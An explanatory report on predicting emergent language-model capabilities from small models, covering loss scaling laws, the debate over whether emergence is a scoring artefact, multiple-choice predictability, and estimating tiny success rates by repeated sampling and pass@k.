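# Predicting emergent AI capabilities from proxy tasks and fine-grained metrics, and where such forecasts fail for open-ended tasks

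## What is being forecast, and why it is hard

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and it writes by choosing one token after another. These models are trained at many sizes, and large ones can do things that small ones of the same design cannot do at all. Capability forecasting is the attempt to predict, before a large model is trained, what it will be able to do, using evidence from small, cheap models.

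Researchers can often accurately predict how well a larger model will guess the next token. They are much worse at predicting when models will be able to add numbers or write working code, especially if no existing model can do so yet.

### Loss, parameters and compute

A large model has billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers on which its behaviour depends. In pretraining, the main stage of training, an algorithm runs the model over ordinary text and slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. The error on one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the error is 0.69 when p is 1/2 and 4.6 when p is 1/100. Pretraining loss is the average of these errors over a large sample of text, so a lower loss is better.

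Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the usual rule that compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so its training took about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

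Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss falls along a simple curve, a power law. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added a constant to it. In the notation of Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, the loss scaling law reads:

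L = cN^(−α) + L₀

L is the loss and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. Researchers fit the positive constants c and α to the measured losses. L₀ is the irreducible loss, which Henighan and colleagues interpret as the unpredictability of the data. For example, no model can be certain which word follows "my favourite colour is". Henighan and colleagues could not yet estimate L₀ meaningfully for language. Kaplan and colleagues' version omits L₀ and has an α of about 0.076, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95.

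Loss is predictable largely because it averages over a vast number of small guesses, so a jump in any one of them barely moves the average. One attempt to explain the shape of the loss curve, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), starts from the hypothesis that uncertainty about the next token shrinks as a power law as the context gets longer.

A model's loss depends on how much text it trains on as well as on its parameter count. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the Chinchilla study, models loss as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Developers now train some small models on far more text than the compute-optimal amount under this formula, to get a model that is cheap to run. Two models with the same parameter count can therefore differ greatly in ability, and many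 forecasts use compute or loss as their measure of scale instead.

### Abilities that appear abruptly

Lower loss goes with better performance on average across many tasks, but the relation can break down on a particular task. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As scale increases, performance stays near the level of random guessing until some threshold, then climbs well above chance. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, describe this as the most used definition in the academic literature, though they favour a stricter one that also requires an identifiable mechanism inside the model. The behavioural definition is the useful one for forecasting, because the aim is to predict what the model will do.

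The standard illustration is arithmetic in GPT-3, the OpenAI model family that *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced. A typical question was "What is 556 plus 497?" Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, give the results for three-digit addition:

| Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Below 6 billion | under 1% |
| 13 billion | 8% |
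| 175 billion | 80% |

Kaplan and colleagues' formula, which assumes ample training text, predicts a loss at 175 billion parameters only about 18% lower than at 13 billion. Accuracy on these sums rose tenfold over the same increase in model size.

Ganguli and colleagues compare forecasting a model's performance on one task to forecasting the weather on one day, which is harder than predicting a seasonal average. Each task is a tiny part of what a model does, and performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns this intuition into a theory. It assumes that a model learns many separate skills, each all at once, starting with those most often needed to predict the training text. If the frequencies of these skills follow a power law, the many small drops in loss add up to a power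 law too. The paper's evidence from real language models is tentative. But if the theory is roughly right, the smooth loss curve gives a forecaster little information about which skill comes next, unless the forecaster also knows how often that skill is needed.

Wei and colleagues warn against treating the threshold (about 13 billion parameters for addition) as a fact about the task. In their list, DeepMind's Gopher needed 280 billion parameters to beat chance on a group of subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, while Chinchilla did so on a similar group with 70 billion and about the same compute. Thresholds also fall as training improves. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) report accuracies between 98.5% and 100% on three-digit addition for three newer models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their sums involved no carrying, which makes them easier than 556 plus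 497, but the improvement over GPT-3 is still very large.

Even a fixed model's score depends on the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 got 15.4% of two-digit additions right with no worked example, 73.0% with one and 55.5% with fifty. Researchers also dispute how much of the apparent jump in capability comes from all-or-nothing scoring.

### The forecasting problem

The hard form of the problem is to predict whether a larger model will succeed at a task, at what scale, and how well, using only models that score zero or no better than guessing. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) separate this from the easier case in which existing models have already begun to improve. They write that highly accurate predictions are possible in the easier case, but they knew of no earlier method that could predict the point of emergence when every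 existing model was still at chance.

Forecasters cannot extrapolate a trend from scores that are all zero. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 1 in 1,000. On a test of 100 questions, it will score zero about nine times in ten, the same score as a model with no ability, and a model three times better will usually score zero too. Hu and colleagues define a test's resolution as the smallest difference in success probability it can detect, and they improve it by sampling answers until some pass. Small gains can also be hard to detect on multiple-choice tests, because guessing among four options earns 25% on average and the noise around that figure can be larger than the gain.

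Scores that stay flat as models grow also don't show whether a larger model will do better or a different design is needed. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers named the model's architecture and training objective as possible reasons and proposed a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without those changes, so according to Wei and colleagues, more scale was enough.

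Chance in training also makes forecasting harder. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) builds on earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, which found that models of the same size that differ only in their random starting values tend either to solve a task reliably or to fail it entirely. The share that succeed grows with model size. The 2026 paper followed open Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. It also found sudden gains at random times within single runs, which occur when a model learns which earlier tokens to use for the task. If larger models behave the same way, forecasts should give the probability that a model of each size will have a capability, rather than a single size at which it appears.

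### Three forecasts that are easy to confuse

Papers that report a successful forecast may be answering quite different questions.

One thing to forecast is the scale at which an ability first appears. Snell and colleagues forecast this point as a level of pretraining loss. Even if such a forecast is exactly right, we still don't know whether a model past that point will answer 10% or 90% of the questions correctly.

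A forecast can also target the score of one particular larger model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known example, a prediction of GPT-4's success on programming problems. The prediction relied on smaller models that could already solve those problems some of the time, so it is little evidence that abilities the smaller models lack entirely can be forecast.

The remaining question is which training recipe (the choice of data, architecture and training method) will turn out better. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses small models to rank 25 text datasets by how well a one-billion-parameter model will perform after training on each. Only the order matters in this kind of forecast. If a forecaster expects 40% from one recipe and 50% from another, and the true results are 20% and 30%, the ranking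 is perfect even though both predicted scores are 20 points too high. A method's success at ranking recipes is therefore weak evidence that it can predict scores, and even weaker evidence that it can predict when a new ability will appear.

The forecast someone needs depends on the decision they face. Developers mostly want rankings and scores. OpenAI explains that extensive tuning is not feasible on a training run as large as GPT-4's, so developers have to base their choices on small runs. Loss is an imperfect guide to those choices, because models with nearly the same loss can differ sharply in what they can do. Testing capabilities directly often can't replace it. Patel and colleagues point out that evaluating the newest models may take human experts or outside experiments, and that small models can all look alike on hard tasks.

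Safety evaluators care more about when an ability first appears. Snell and colleagues mention deception, help with biological weapons and malicious software as abilities that policymakers would need time to prepare for. Ganguli and colleagues note that a harmful ability may exist in a large model but in none of the smaller ones, so a clean result on the smaller models doesn't rule it out in the large one. A developer who ranks two datasets wrongly wastes some compute, while an evaluator who predicts a dangerous ability one model generation too late may have no safeguards ready.

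### What "open-ended" means

Ganguli and colleagues use "open-ended" to describe models, which accept almost any input and produce outputs that are hard to foresee. Applied to tasks, the term can mean three things, which pose very different problems for a forecaster.

Some tasks, such as three-digit addition or writing a short function that must pass a set of tests, ask for a free-form answer that a program can check. This format helps forecasters because the model has no list of answers to pick from, so random guessing scores close to zero and even rare successes suggest some ability.

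A long task takes many dependent steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, but a program can still check the result. An example is finding and fixing a bug in a large codebase. Length makes these tasks hard because an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

In this report, an open-ended task is one, such as drafting a research plan, that has many acceptable results and no automatic check for whether a given result is good. Such a task can still be given a pass-or-fail score. Hu and colleagues suggest counting an answer as a pass if GPT-4 judges it better than GPT-4's own. The forecast then predicts GPT-4's verdicts, which may or may not track the quality of the answers.

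### The steps of a forecast

Forecasts of all these kinds follow much the same procedure, and the GPT-4 programming prediction shows it in order.

1. Choose a score. OpenAI used HumanEval, a set of Python problems with automatic tests, and took the average logarithm of the pass rate. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty.
2. Measure small models. All of them had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, so the method covered only problems that every model solved at least once, given a large number of attempts.
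3. Fit a formula. The negative of that average fell roughly as a power law in compute, αC^(−k), with α and k as positive constants.
4. Extrapolate. OpenAI read off the formula's value at GPT-4's compute and registered the prediction before training ended.
5. Check the forecast against the finished model. For the third-easiest group the prediction was very accurate. The other groups came out almost as well, except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than forecast.

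The last step is the easiest to skip, because a formula that closely fits the existing points already looks like a success. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, show that a close fit can mislead even when forecasting loss. The Chinchilla formula described the Chinchilla study's runs at fixed compute budgets well when fitted to all of them, but did noticeably worse when fitted only to the low-compute runs and tested on runs with up to 50 times more compute. Their own formula extrapolated better, across compute gaps of up to 1,000-fold, in experiments with models of up to 2 billion parameters.

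*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) ran the same kind of test on one benchmark with checkable free-form answers. It found forecasts useful when the small models used at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute, but errors grew when they used less. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that only further experiments at larger scale can establish that a trend from small models continues, so testing more small models would not have revealed this limit.

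## Choosing a score that registers small gains

Exact-match scoring counts an answer as right only if every token in it is right. A model can therefore get much better at the parts of an answer while its score hardly moves. Suppose the answer to a sum has five tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p, whatever happens on the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵:

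| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 3.75 |
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Raising the model's accuracy on each token from 0.25 to 0.50 adds only 3 percentage points to its exact-match score, while the slightly larger increase from 0.50 to 0.80 adds 30.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the emergent abilities reported up to then probably come from scoring of this kind, while the models themselves improve smoothly. They start from the loss scaling law. The error on a token is −log p, so p = exp(−loss), and if the loss falls smoothly as models grow, p rises smoothly too. For an answer of K tokens they then get two approximate formulas:

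exact-match accuracy ≈ p^K

token edit distance ≈ K(1 − p)

Token edit distance is the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. The last column of the table gives this distance for five-token answers. The distance falls in proportion to the error rate per token, whereas accuracy stays near zero for a while and then climbs steeply, especially for longer answers. Neither formula is exact, because errors in real answers aren't independent and the edit-distance formula doesn't account for answers that are too long or too short.

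Schaeffer and colleagues give two more causes of apparent jumps. Small tests have too few questions to distinguish a weak model from one with no ability. Model families also tend to include only a few large models, and without sizes in between, steep but steady improvement looks like a jump.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Performance showed the familiar jump under exact match when the answer had four or five digits, but the same answers improved smoothly with model size when scored by token edit distance.

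They then went back to exact match and generated more test questions. On the larger tests all four models scored above chance, including the smallest, and accuracy shrank roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^K predicts. For forecasting, this is arguably the more useful result, because it keeps the score that people care about and still finds a signal in small models. (Sampling many answers to each question can do the same job.)

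The evidence from other tasks is less direct. BIG-Bench is a large collection of tests for language models, and Schaeffer and colleagues examined a hand-labelled list of the emergent abilities found on it. More than 92% appeared under two scores: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that is 1 if the model's most probable choice is right and 0 otherwise. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the tasks use those two scores. With over 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 model families, some curves could also appear to jump by chance.

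Schaeffer and colleagues also measured emergence automatically, dividing the gap between a family's best and worst results by the typical step from one model to the next. With a cut-off of 100, this measure flagged at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scores. Berti and colleagues think that cut-off was too strict. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. The hand-labelled count doesn't depend on the cut-off.

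Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. A family of small networks got steadily better at recognising single handwritten digits, but showed an abrupt jump when success required getting every digit in a set right. This shows that a score can create the appearance of emergence, though not that this happened in every language model. Schaeffer and colleagues write that they don't claim language models cannot have emergent abilities.

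### Partial credit and exact success

Berti and colleagues doubt that token edit distance measures arithmetic skill. Their example is 4237 + 5487 = 9724. If each digit is a token, the answers 2724 and 9723 are both one token away from the correct answer, but the first is off by 7,000 and the second by 1.

A forecaster can live with this, up to a point. The score doesn't have to measure arithmetic skill, as long as it improves in step with the success rate it is supposed to predict. But the same edit distance can go with very different success rates. Take five-token answers with one wrong token on average:

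- If errors fall independently, the model gets 33% of answers exactly right.
- If it always gets exactly one digit wrong, perhaps because it can't carry, it gets 0%.
- If it gets four answers in five perfectly right and every digit of the fifth one wrong, it gets 80%.

Forecasters can use a smooth edit-distance curve to predict exact-match success only if they also know how errors cluster, and the clustering may change as models grow.

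Berti and colleagues also object to how the 2023 paper plots its larger tests. The accuracy axis is logarithmic, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gradual. They are right that anyone using the model would notice such a rise. But a logarithmic axis is useful for checking whether small models were already improving, because it separates 0.1% from 1%. Their complaint that the match between formula and data is only visual, with no error bounds, is harder to answer, since four models are too few to test a curve well.

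Users may also have no interest in partial credit. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, and so is a program that almost runs. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, forecast a fine-grained score and then convert the result back to accuracy, because people usually care about accuracy. That conversion is also a prediction, and it can be wrong even when the forecast of the fine-grained score is right.

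### Jumps that survive finer scores

Token edit distance is no help on multiple-choice questions, so there Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score. For one question it is

Brier score = Σ (yᵢ − qᵢ)²

The sum runs over the choices, where qᵢ is the probability the model gives to choice i, and yᵢ is 1 for the right choice and 0 for the others. A perfect score is 0, and lower is better. On BIG-Bench tasks where the scores of Google's LaMDA models had jumped under right-or-wrong grading, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

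Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them throughout training on 12 datasets. When they plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size, the three models fell on the same curve. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were the exam collections MMLU and C-Eval and two sets of school maths problems, one in English and one in Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

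Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the Brier score and with the probability of the correct choice. Both scores are continuous, and both still showed a turning point at the same loss.

The Brier score fell somewhat before the turning point, but Du and colleagues don't count this as progress, because a model can lower its score without using the question at all. Imagine a four-choice test on which each letter is right equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on A gets a Brier score of 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, or 1.5 on average. A model that always gives each letter 25% gets 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, which is half the first model's score. Only a Brier score below 0.75 is evidence that a model can answer any of the questions, and the models in this experiment didn't get there until their loss reached the threshold.

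Du and colleagues apply the same test to the LaMDA results. They estimate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on the four tasks shown, so most of the smooth improvement would come from models learning to spread probability across the answer options. The estimate rests on a guess about how the 2023 paper normalised its scores, but the general point does not depend on it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes the debate as moving from whether a score is continuous to how to read it against a baseline. Learning to hedge is a different kind of progress from learning the answers, and there is no particular reason for a trend in the first to continue into the second.

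The loss threshold is of limited help to forecasters because nobody can identify it until some model has crossed it. The value of 2.2 is also specific to one mixture of text and one tokenizer, and Du and colleagues warn that losses of models trained on different data aren't directly comparable.

Wu and Lo offer an explanation for why scores stay flat before a jump. They tested 56 models with a version of the Brier score that uses only the correct choice's share of the probability. Performance still jumped on MMLU and a BIG-Bench arithmetic test, but the curve became smooth on a test of questions in Persian. They also sorted the questions by difficulty. As models grew, they did worse and then better on the hardest questions, while on the easiest they did better, then worse, then better again. Before the jump, the two trends roughly cancelled, so the average barely moved.

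One of the hard questions is about which way heat doesn't flow under the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave an average probability of 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the word "doesn't", and 0.18 to the correct choice, "cold to hot without external energy". Models that have learned some physics but still overlook the negation can do worse than models that are guessing, and a forecaster who looks only at the average would miss this.

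Other work finds jumps even without all-or-nothing scoring. Berti and colleagues list four tasks, including French-to-English translation and naming chemical elements, on which Wei and colleagues had seen sharp improvement even with partial credit. They also describe experiments by Gu and colleagues, who mixed made-up biographies into ordinary web text. As models grew, their loss on the biographies changed abruptly, even though loss is about as fine-grained as a score can be. By contrast, Berti and colleagues also report a study by Sun and Wang of more than 5,000 models from public leaderboards, which found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. But pooling so many different models could hide jumps that occur at different model sizes, so the study is weak evidence about any single family.

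*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. That seems fair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that researchers try different scores, prompts and mixes of easy and hard questions before they call an ability emergent. Some jumps also depend on the random seed of a training run, and changing the score will not remove that dependence.

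### Why multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict

Multiple choice looks like the easy case, because the test supplies the right answer and a researcher can read off the probability a model gives it. This probability does improve smoothly with scale. Accuracy often doesn't, and Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced where the predictability goes. Accuracy on a question comes out of a chain of four quantities:

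1. The log-likelihood of the right choice, which is the sum of log p over its tokens.
2. The probability of the right choice, which is the exponential of the log-likelihood. At this point the choice competes with everything else the model could have written, so the number is usually small.
3. The right choice's share among the choices, which is its probability divided by the total probability of all the choices on offer.
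4. Accuracy, which is 1 if the right choice has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

They followed five families of open models through this chain on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured the correlation, from −1 to 1, between training compute and each quantity. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the correlation for log-likelihood was above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. Turning log-likelihoods into probabilities keeps the models in the same order, so the rank correlation stayed the same. After they divided the probability by the total for the available choices, only about 40% of questions were still above 0.75. Accuracy correlated with compute even less. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

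The loss of predictability comes from the wrong choices. A larger model may give more probability to the right choice and, at the same time, even more to a tempting wrong one. Suppose a question has four choices, and the two least likely stay at 0.005 each:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right choice | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the tempting wrong choice | 0.01 | 0.05 |
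| Log-likelihood of the right choice | −3.91 | −3.22 |
| Right choice's share among the four | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Answer | right | wrong |

A model can double the probability it gives the right choice and still go from answering a question correctly to getting it wrong, if the probability of a wrong choice rises even more. A forecaster who tracked only the log-likelihood of the right choice would have expected improvement.

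The Brier score doesn't help here, because it also depends on how probability is shared among the answer choices. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it tracked compute slightly less closely than the correct choice's share did. Their 2023 paper had used the Brier score to smooth out jumps, but a smooth curve can still be hard to predict.

A score that leaves out the wrong choices can miss the difference between a correct and an incorrect answer. If the right choice has a 0.4 share of the probability and the other three have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly. If one wrong choice has all of the remaining 0.6, it answers incorrectly. The version of the Brier score that Wu and Lo use is the same in both cases.

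Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these effects don't average out over a long test, because moving probability from one wrong choice to another changes accuracy only when one of them is close to overtaking the right choice. A better forecast would therefore need a trend for every wrong choice on every question. They were somewhat encouraged that right and wrong choices tend to gain probability together. But for a given probability of the right choice, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude, and the study left open whether such trends can be extrapolated. It also measured correlations, which don't show how many points a prediction of benchmark accuracy would be off.

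*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) is a partial step toward a score that registers small gains. It proposes a statistical model of test results that uses a language model's preference for every answer choice, while the usual approach uses only whether the top choice was correct.

### Matching the score to the answer format

The chain suggests that log-likelihood follows scale closely but is only loosely tied to accuracy, while the correct choice's share of the probability is tied more closely to accuracy but is noisier. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) saw this trade-off in practice in *DataDecide*. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 text datasets. They then used the smaller models to predict which of two datasets would give the better billion-parameter model, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

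With very small models, the plain probability of the right choice predicted the winner at least as well as any other score. Once the small models used about a tenth of the final compute, accuracy and the scores that take wrong choices into account tended to predict better. On two sets of programming problems, accuracy was useless in small models because they were all too weak, but the probability of a correct solution predicted the winner about 80% of the time. On two sets of maths problems, using probability to score the small models didn't help. Predictions there became good only when Magnusson and colleagues also replaced accuracy with probability as the thing to predict. That makes the forecast easier, but they leave open whether it is justified.

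A score that registers small gains is easiest to find for short answers with only one correct wording. The log-likelihood of such an answer is the sum of log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token after the question and the correct tokens before it. If a model gives the five tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95, the log-likelihood is −1.18. Its exponential, 0.31, is the model's chance of writing exactly this answer when it samples from its own probabilities. Unlike the p^K formula, this calculation doesn't assume that errors are independent, and it works even when the chance is far too small for a test to detect. Token edit distance is a fallback when a company lets outsiders see a model's answers but not its probabilities.

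Researchers often divide the log-likelihood by the length of the answer, because longer texts are less probable. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, divides by the number of bytes. This can change which choice scores highest. A two-token choice with a probability of 0.5 for each token has a total probability of 0.25, and a six-token choice with 0.7 for each token has 0.12, but the longer choice scores higher when the log-likelihood is divided by the number of tokens. Two papers that use different rules may therefore report different accuracies for the same model, and a forecaster has to use the same rule for the small models and the large one.

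A longer answer, such as a worked solution to a maths problem, can be correctly worded in many ways, so the probability of any one wording greatly understates the chance of success. That probability can still be a useful predictor. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* used the average log-likelihood of reference solutions to predict how often models would solve school maths problems, and the fit was visibly closer than with compute as the predictor.

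| Answer format | Score for the small models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer, one correct wording | Log-likelihood of the whole answer | Needs access to the model's probabilities |
| Multiple choice, to rank training recipes with very small models | Probability of the right choice | Ignores tempting wrong choices |
| Multiple choice, to predict accuracy | Probability of every choice on each question | Nobody knows how well trends for wrong choices extrapolate |
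| Long answer that a program can check | Log-likelihood of a reference solution, or the measured pass rate | A reference is one solution among many, and low pass rates take many samples to measure |

The 2024 study by Schaeffer and colleagues covered only multiple-choice tests. The fall from 90% to 40% comes from comparing the right choice with a short, fixed list of wrong ones. Written answers have no such list, so the figure can't be applied to them.

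## Measuring very small success rates by repeated sampling

When a program can check the answers, a forecaster can skip stand-in scores and measure the pass rate itself, even in models that almost always fail. The cost is a very large number of samples. Hu and colleagues call their version of this PassUntil. For each question on a test, it works as follows:

1. Sample one answer from the model.
2. Check it, for example by running unit tests (short automatic tests of a program).
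3. Keep sampling until r answers have passed. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 to limit the cost.
4. Record K, the number of answers sampled, and report r/K as the success rate on that question.
5. Give up on a question after a maximum number of samples, which was 100,000 on most of their tasks and 10,000 on HumanEval.

The score for the whole test is the average over its questions.

A model that solves each HumanEval problem once in 10,000 tries on average will score zero 98% of the time if it gets one try at each of the 164 problems. With 10,000 tries at each, it will produce about 164 passes, which is easily enough to distinguish it from a model that succeeds half as often.

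Small models do have success rates in this range. Hu and colleagues' models with 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5 billion parameters solved one hard HumanEval problem 0.06%, 0.19% and 0.81% of the time, respectively.

### Why token probabilities are not enough

Sampling 100,000 answers is useful even when the model's probabilities are available, because the probability of one reference program understates the chance of success, as it does with worked maths solutions. If a thousand correct programs, perhaps differing only in their variable names, each have a probability of 1 in 100,000, the model succeeds 1% of the time, which is a thousand times the probability of any one of them.

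A model can write even a unique answer as several different token sequences. Hu and colleagues point out that GPT-4's tokenizer can represent the string "123" as one, two or three tokens. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, calculating its success rate would also require including every line of reasoning that leads to the right answer.

Comparing a sampled program with a reference solution can't replace running it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced HumanEval, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) scored programs by how much text they shared with the reference, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones.

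### What r/K estimates

Suppose each sample passes with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the r-th pass comes on sample K is

P(K) = C(K−1, r−1) p^r (1−p)^(K−r)

where C(K−1, r−1) is the number of ways to place the earlier r−1 passes among the first K−1 samples. The value of p that makes the observed K most probable is r/K, so r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate.

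The estimate is still too high on average. With r = 1, the expected value of 1/K is −p ln p/(1−p), which is about 0.047 when the true rate is 0.01. The bias comes from occasional early passes. A model with a 1% success rate has a 1% chance of passing on its first try, and the estimate is then 100%.

| True success rate | Average estimate, r = 1 | Average estimate, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
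| 0.01 | 0.047 | 0.019 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00092 | 0.00020 |

Averaging over more questions reduces the noise but not this bias. The bias also distorts trends, because with r = 1 it is proportionally larger for weaker models. If one model succeeds at a rate of 0.01 and another at 0.0001, their true rates differ by a factor of 100, but their average estimates differ by a factor of only about 50. A forecaster would conclude that ability grows more slowly with scale than it does.

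For r of 2 or more, using (r−1)/(K−1) removes the bias. This formula leaves out the last sample, which is always a pass because the run ends on the rth pass. The estimate is still very noisy with r = 2. With r = 10, it is typically off by about 35% on a single question when p is small.

It is unclear how much the bias affected Hu and colleagues' results. The pass rates they list for two HumanEval problems are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests that those rates came from fixed runs of 1,600 answers, where the share of passes is an unbiased estimate.

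The expected number of samples is r/p. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, that means 20,000 samples per question for r = 2 and 100,000 for r = 10.

When no answer passes within 100,000 samples, the estimated success rate is zero, but the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, because a model with that rate has a 5% chance of failing every time. With HumanEval's cap of 10,000 samples, the bound rises to about 3 in 10,000. Hu and colleagues describe the method as having infinite resolution in theory, but in practice the sampling budget limits it. On three of their eight tasks testing whether models could pick up odd patterns from examples, at least one of the smallest models never passed.

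### Success in k tries

Many papers report repeated sampling as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers passes. For a single question,

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k

A success rate of 1% gives a pass@100 of 63%. This is also the probability that PassUntil with r = 1 stops within 100 samples, so the two methods use the same information. PassUntil counts the samples needed to reach a set number of passes, while pass@k measures whether at least one of k samples passes.

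The obvious way to estimate pass@k is to measure p and put it into the formula, but the result is too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead sample n answers, where n is at least k, count the c that pass, and compute

1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)

One estimate of pass@k is the share of all possible groups of k sampled answers that contain at least one pass. With 2 passes in 200 samples, this gives a pass@100 of 75%, while the simple formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, with p = 0.01, gives 63%.

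To get pass@k for a whole test, evaluators must calculate it for each question and then average the results. Two questions with success rates of 1% each have an average pass@100 of 63%, while two with rates of 2% and 0% have an average pass@100 of 43%, even though the average success rate is the same. Chen and colleagues' model Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. If every problem had been equally hard, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them.

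### When a tiny rate means something

Grading errors that are too rare to matter on an ordinary test can outnumber the real successes of a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If a checker wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 incorrect answers, it will pass about 11 of that model's 10,000 answers, and ten of those will be wrong. A larger model that succeeds twice as often will have a measured success rate only 9% higher.

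Unit tests sometimes pass incorrect programs. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and a later version, HumanEval+, adds many more. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran programs that had passed the original tests on the larger set. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that turned out to be wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same relationship on three sets of programming problems. These false passes inflate the scores of the weaker models that forecasters extrapolate from. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because false passes accumulate as fast as true ones.

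Rejecting correct answers matters less than accepting wrong ones. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study that sampled 10,000 answers per problem, warns that unit tests can also reject correct programs. If they reject half of every model's correct programs, all the measured rates are halved but the trend remains.

Lucky guesses cause the same problem as a faulty checker. One of Hu and colleagues' tasks asks for the film that a row of emojis describes, and an answer passes if it contains the title, so a film called "It" is very easy to get right. They removed 9 of the 50 questions because the titles were common words, after finding that large and small models passed such questions about equally often. They also removed 3 of 50 questions about dates because the questions contained the answer.

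A single bad question can inflate the average. If 41 questions have a true success rate of 1 in 10,000 and models pass one more question 5% of the time by luck, the average over all 42 is 0.13%, or 13 times the rate on the good questions. The common-word rule doesn't depend on any model's scores, which is useful because dropping questions on the grounds that small models do surprisingly well on them would bias the trend.

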